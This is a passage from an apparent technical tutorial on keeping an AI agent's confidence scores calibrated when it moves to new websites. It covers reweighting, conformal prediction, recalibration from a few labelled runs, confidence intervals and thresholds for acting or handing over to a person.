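The agent in the earlier example reports 0.9 confidence both on familiar pages, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and on odd pages, where it succeeds 55% of the time. Of 80 old runs at 0.9, 70 involved familiar pages and 10 involved odd ones. Both page types are equally common on the new sites, so each familiar run gets a weight of 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.57 and each odd run gets 0.5/0.125 = 4. The weighted success rate is 0.75, which is correct for the new sites.

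In practice the operator has to estimate the ratio. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability $r$ of being new, that input's weight is $r/(1-r)$. For an odd page, $r$ should be 0.8, which again gives a weight of 4.

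Large weights make the estimate depend on few runs. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 35 for these 80 runs. Agents make this problem worse, because the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its steps, each taken given the steps before it. A run of 20 steps that are each 1.5 times as common as before has a weight of about 3,300, so a handful of old runs can determine the whole estimate.

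The method fails on a page that never occurred in the old data, because $p(x)$ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and there is no old run to reweight. It also doesn't correct for concept shift, such as the "Continue" button that now places the order. The inputs look the same, so the weights stay at 1 and the estimated success rate doesn't change.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this problem using unlabelled data alone. For example, an action might succeed 75% of the time on one site and 25% of the time on another whose pages look identical. The agent can't tell from unlabelled runs which site it is on, so any confidence it assigns to the action will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

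Afrin and Shihab's experiments used language models as judges, which estimated the probability that another model's answer was correct. Reweighting worked on shifts they had constructed to satisfy its assumptions, but failed on real shifts between subjects such as mathematics and summarisation. The classifier that estimated the ratio took counts of words and word pairs in the question as its inputs, and the researchers traced the failure to those inputs. They warn that a failed correction doesn't prove concept shift, because the new inputs may lie outside the old data, the estimated ratio may be wrong, or there may be too few cases.

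### Estimating the success rate from confidence

An operator who can't correct each confidence score may still want to know roughly how often the agent succeeds on the new site. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate this. The operator uses old labelled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the agent's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new site.

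For example, if an agent succeeded in 70% of its old runs, and 70% of all those runs, successful or not, had a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 45% of its runs on a new site exceed that threshold, its estimated success rate there is 45%. The individual confidences need not be calibrated, but the share of runs above the threshold must still match the success rate on the new site.

Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on old data. "Average confidence" uses the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy. "Disagreement" trains two networks and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which they disagree. The threshold method here uses entropy instead of the highest probability.

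| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted photographs | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method had the smallest error in every row, but its error was much larger when the photographs showed kinds of animal or object absent from training. Those rows most closely resemble the situation of an agent on pages it has never seen. The disagreement method did very badly on product reviews, perhaps because both networks started from the same pretrained weights.

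Garg and colleagues also prove that every such estimate depends on an assumption about the shift, such as whether it is label shift or covariate shift. So a falling estimate is a reason to check some runs, but a steady estimate is weak reassurance.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose an operator wants the set to contain the correct action for an agent 90% of the time. The operator takes 99 old decisions with known correct actions and scores each one by 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct action. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new decision, the set contains every action whose score is at or below the threshold. The agent could act when the set has one action and ask for help when it has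 several.

The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average over all decisions. If 10 of 100 sets miss the correct action and 50 of the sets contain a single action, all ten misses could fall among those 50. An agent that acts only when its set contains a single action would then be right only 80% of the time when it acts.

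Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting the old scores with the density ratio. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the latter figure to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. But the problem had only five input variables, and the researchers created the shift by resampling the data.

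Their formula also shows what happens on an unfamiliar page. The new case gets a share of the total weight,

$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)}$$

and the method assigns that share to an infinitely high score. Once the share exceeds 10%, the 90% threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible action. With 99 old decisions whose weights average 1, this happens when the new page's weight exceeds 11. The guarantee then still holds, but the set is useless for choosing an action. Capping the weights keeps the sets small and gives up the guarantee for such pages. In the wing experiment, one type of classifier was sometimes certain that an input was new, which made its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99.

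Inputs that were present but rare in the old data can still loosen coverage bounds. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

Several newer methods replace exact knowledge of the shift with a different assumption:

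- *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the ratio from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a prompt's meaning. On MMLU's exam subjects its sets contained the right answer more reliably than ordinary conformal sets did.
- *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles an unknown mixture of known groups. Its guarantee needs a multicalibrated classifier that identifies the group, so it offers no protection for a new group.
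- *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans movements among other moving agents. Its guarantee holds only while the distribution of scores moves by no more than a distance fixed in advance.

Acting on the sets can itself shift the distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies motion planning in which other agents react when one agent becomes more cautious. Its method alternates between calibrating on recorded movements and deploying the updated controller until the results settle. A similar problem arises when an agent starts asking for help more often, because the replies lead it to states that the old runs never reached.

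Other agents can also cause a shift. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates a language model answering alone and then lets it read other agents' answers. The questions stay the same, but the model's scores change as it conforms to the others, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies and reweighting the questions can't restore it. An attacker who controls the other agents' messages can cause this shift deliberately.

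A guarantee for each step is weaker than one for the whole run. For all 20 sets in a run to contain the correct action with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the correlation between steps, each set needs a guarantee of 99.5%. The sets then become larger, and the agent has to ask for help more often.

### Learning from several past environments

An operator with labelled runs from several sites can check whether a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy at each site. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 chance of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relation to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

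Pooling runs across sites can hide this variation. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence on equal numbers of runs at five sites, and those runs succeed 97%, 95%, 92%, 88% and 78% of the time. The pooled success rate is 90%, but the rate at the next site could easily be as low as 78%. A thousand runs from these five sites would give a precise estimate of their average success rate, but would still include only five sites from which to estimate how much sites differ.

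Wald and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a non-decreasing correction curve $z$. One pools all the data. The other chooses the curve with the smallest error in the worst environment $e$:

$$\min_z \max_e \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(c_{e,i}) - Y_{e,i}\bigr)^2$$

They also trained networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, accuracy was 66.7% with standard training, 71.2% with either correction curve and 75.8% with the penalty. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% with standard training, 33.1% with the pooled curve, 37.2% with the worst-case curve and 44.2% with the penalty. These results are promising, but they measure accuracy and don't establish that confidence was calibrated at the new hospital or in the new regions.

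A predictor that is calibrated in every past environment is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Extending this to new environments requires stronger assumptions. For a simple linear model with bell-shaped data, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration extends to all environments of the same type if there are more than twice as many training environments as unreliable features. Ten such features would require at least 21 environments. An agent's activations contain thousands of numbers, so the theorem would require far more environments than a few past websites.

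Labelled data from past environments can also make unlabelled runs in a new one more useful. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict, from 20 unlabelled questions, how another model's confidence relates to its accuracy on questions of that kind. They trained it on 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled subjects, for example 80% biology and 20% history.

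The recalibrator predicts the accuracy of answers above each of ten confidence levels. Li and colleagues penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate makes a user accept too many wrong answers. They used the predictions to choose a confidence threshold above which PaLM2-Large, a Google model, should be right at least 90% of the time on MMLU. This threshold met the target on 85% of the test mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects together. However, it accepted fewer of the correct answers, 80% instead of 88%.

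The new MMLU mixtures contained only familiar subjects. Li and colleagues also held out ten of the 150 language-genre combinations in a sentence-inference task, and report that the method extrapolated well to them. An equivalent method for agents would need labelled runs from many sites, and could still fail on a site where familiar pages lead to unfamiliar outcomes.

### What a few labelled runs can correct

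Labels from the new environment remove the need to guess how outcomes have changed. Afrin and Shihab tested corrections that used only a small number of them. They had 13 judges score answers in eight subjects, and for each move to a new subject they set aside 16 labelled answers for fitting and 24 for testing. The harm rate, apparently the share of moves in which the correction made scores worse, was 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on the 16 new labels and 0.34 for a logistic curve fitted on the old subject.

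This is encouraging, but the judges' uncorrected confidence was poor to begin with. In the main experiment, their Brier scores on new subjects averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. A very high temperature moves every confidence towards 0.5, so it could have avoided harm just by discarding most of what the judges reported.

A temperature also can't move a confidence across 0.5 when it is applied to the chance that a run succeeds. If runs at 0.9 succeed only 43% of the time on the new site, the closest it can get is 0.5. Platt scaling, the logistic curve in these experiments, adds a constant:

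$$c' = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-a\log\frac{c}{1-c}-b\right)}$$

With $a=1$, changing $b$ corrects for label shift. In the ten-run example, $b=-1.39$ turns the old 0.75 into the correct 0.43. An operator with very few labels could fix $a$ at 1 and fit only $b$. This suits a site where tasks are harder but confidence still ranks runs correctly.

More flexible corrections need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this for Laya, a model that chooses between listed options or assigns scores. Reducing calibration error to below 65% of its published level took 10 labelled items per type of question with a temperature, 20 with a logistic curve, 40 with a histogram and 80 with a non-decreasing step function. The temperature soon stopped improving as labels were added. Its average ECE was 0.089 with 10 items per type and 0.078 with 320, compared with 0.046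 for the logistic curve with 320. The fitting and test items came from the same collection, so these numbers might differ under a real shift.

With so few cases, a logistic curve can become too extreme. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a standard safeguard, which replaces the targets of 1 and 0 by

$$y_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad y_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures. With 36 successes and 4 failures, the targets are 0.97 and 0.17.

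*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reports a study by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples restored most of a decision model's calibration. Roitman attributes this to the model's confidence ranking staying intact under the shift, and recommends collecting 50 to 200 examples.

Afrin and Shihab found that the change in success rate, as measured with the labels, is a poor guide to whether an operator can keep the old calibrator. This change had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcome of the transfer (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). A statistical test based on it detected unacceptable calibrators only 13% of the time, even with 1,024 labels.

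For example, an agent might report a confidence of 0.75 on half its runs on the old site and 0.25 on the other half, with both matching the actual success rates. On a new site, the two groups' success rates are swapped. The agent still succeeds in half its runs, but its calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.5.

The labelled runs should be a random sample from every level of confidence. Reviewers usually check the runs that look doubtful, but a calibrator fitted only on those has no data on the confident failures that an operator would otherwise accept.

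### How many runs to check

Suppose an operator checks 40 runs with high confidence on a new site and finds that 36 succeeded. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range from the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of runs $n$, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

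For 36 out of 40, the interval is 0.77 to 0.96, assuming the runs are independent. If the 40 runs are four attempts at each of ten tasks, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 40/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent runs.

Whether that range is narrow enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct action gain 1, a wrong one lose 9, and doing nothing be worth 0. If the action is correct with probability $p$, its average value is

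$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. At a true success rate of 92%, each action gains 0.2 on average. At 80% it loses 1.0, so one such action cancels the average gain from five at 92%. An agent whose confidence stays at 0.92 while its success rate falls to 80% will keep acting at a loss.

| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate | Average value per action |
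| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 | −3.0 to +0.8 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.77 to 0.96 | −1.3 to +0.6 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| 360 of 400 | 0.87 to 0.93 | −0.3 to +0.3 |

A cautious operator could let the agent act alone only when the whole interval lies above 0.9. That takes 35 successes in 35 runs, or 133 in 140. If the observed success rate is 92%, it takes about 865 runs. An average gain of 0.2 per action may not justify that many checks, and it could be better to continue human review.

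### Setting the threshold

Subramani and colleagues derive the threshold from the values of four outcomes: making a correct call, making a wrong one, and holding back either kind. If holding back is worth $V$ in both cases, a correct action gains $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$, the agent should act when

$$p > \frac{L+V}{G+L}$$

With $G=1$, $L=9$ and $V=0$, the threshold is 0.9. If a person can complete the task correctly, but involving them brings a loss of 0.5, then $V=0.5$ and the threshold rises to 0.95. If nobody is available and the delay brings a loss of 0.5, then $V=-0.5$ and the threshold falls to 0.85. The same agent may need a low threshold for opening a search result and a high one for sending a payment.

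The rule applies to each level of confidence separately. Suppose 80 runs have a calibrated confidence of 0.95 and 20 have 0.75. Together they succeed 91% of the time, but accepting all of them gains only 10, because the first group gains 40 and the second loses 30. An operator who only requires accepted runs to average 90% success could therefore give up most of the benefit. Li and colleagues' thresholds control this kind of average, although their predicted curve can also give the accuracy at each level.

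Handing uncertain cases to a second decision-maker helps only if low confidence indicates likely errors and the second decision-maker is good enough. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast decision models that passed their least confident cases to a slower reasoning model, Qwen3.6, which was right 69% of the time on its own. The last column compares the results with those from passing on random cases.

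| Fast model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 50% handed over | Advantage over random choice at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laya, base | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.76 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| doomGemma, trained | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | +0.03 |

Laya's base version and the slower model were more accurate together than either was alone. Using Kev's confidence to choose which cases to hand over was no better than choosing at random. The trained doomGemma's confidence ranked its answers well, but handing half of the cases to the slower model lowered accuracy because that model was weaker than doomGemma.

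### Testing a predictor on sites it has not seen

A sound test holds out whole websites, tools or applications. If an operator splits runs at random, pages from the same shop end up in both the fitting and the test data, and the predictor can score well by recognising that shop. The operator should choose the calibrator, its input features and the threshold for acting before looking at outcomes from the held-out environments. If the operator plans to refit on a few labelled runs, those runs can't also be used in the test.

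Tasks on a new site are often harder, so a test has to separate the effect of the new environment from the effect of harder tasks. A direct way is to change the environment but keep the tasks the same, as Xuan and colleagues did when they replaced a local search engine with live search. Another is to fit a second calibrator on part of the new site's data. If only the original calibrator does badly on that site, the change of environment is a likelier cause than harder tasks.

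ECE, the Brier score and AUROC belong in separate columns. Where the agent has attempted tasks more than once, the operator should also compute AUROC among attempts at the same task. The values need simple baselines beside them:

- **The base rate.** The old sites' success rate is what an operator would have on arrival. The new site's own rate is a stricter benchmark.
- **The step number.** The operator should fit this baseline on the old sites too.
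- **Always acting and never acting.** Subramani and colleagues include both when they measure the value of tool calls.

For long runs, Lin and colleagues propose measuring ECE at set checkpoints, so that a pooled figure doesn't conceal late overconfidence.

The margin of error has to account for the number of sites as well as the number of runs. If calibration gaps vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over five held-out sites has a standard error of at least 0.045, and the average over 20 sites at least 0.022, even with thousands of runs on each. Afrin and Shihab's main set of 448 transfers came from only eight judges and eight subjects, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole judges and whole subjects. An operator can do the same with agents and sites. It also helps to report the result for each site, because the gap at the next site may be far from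 the average.
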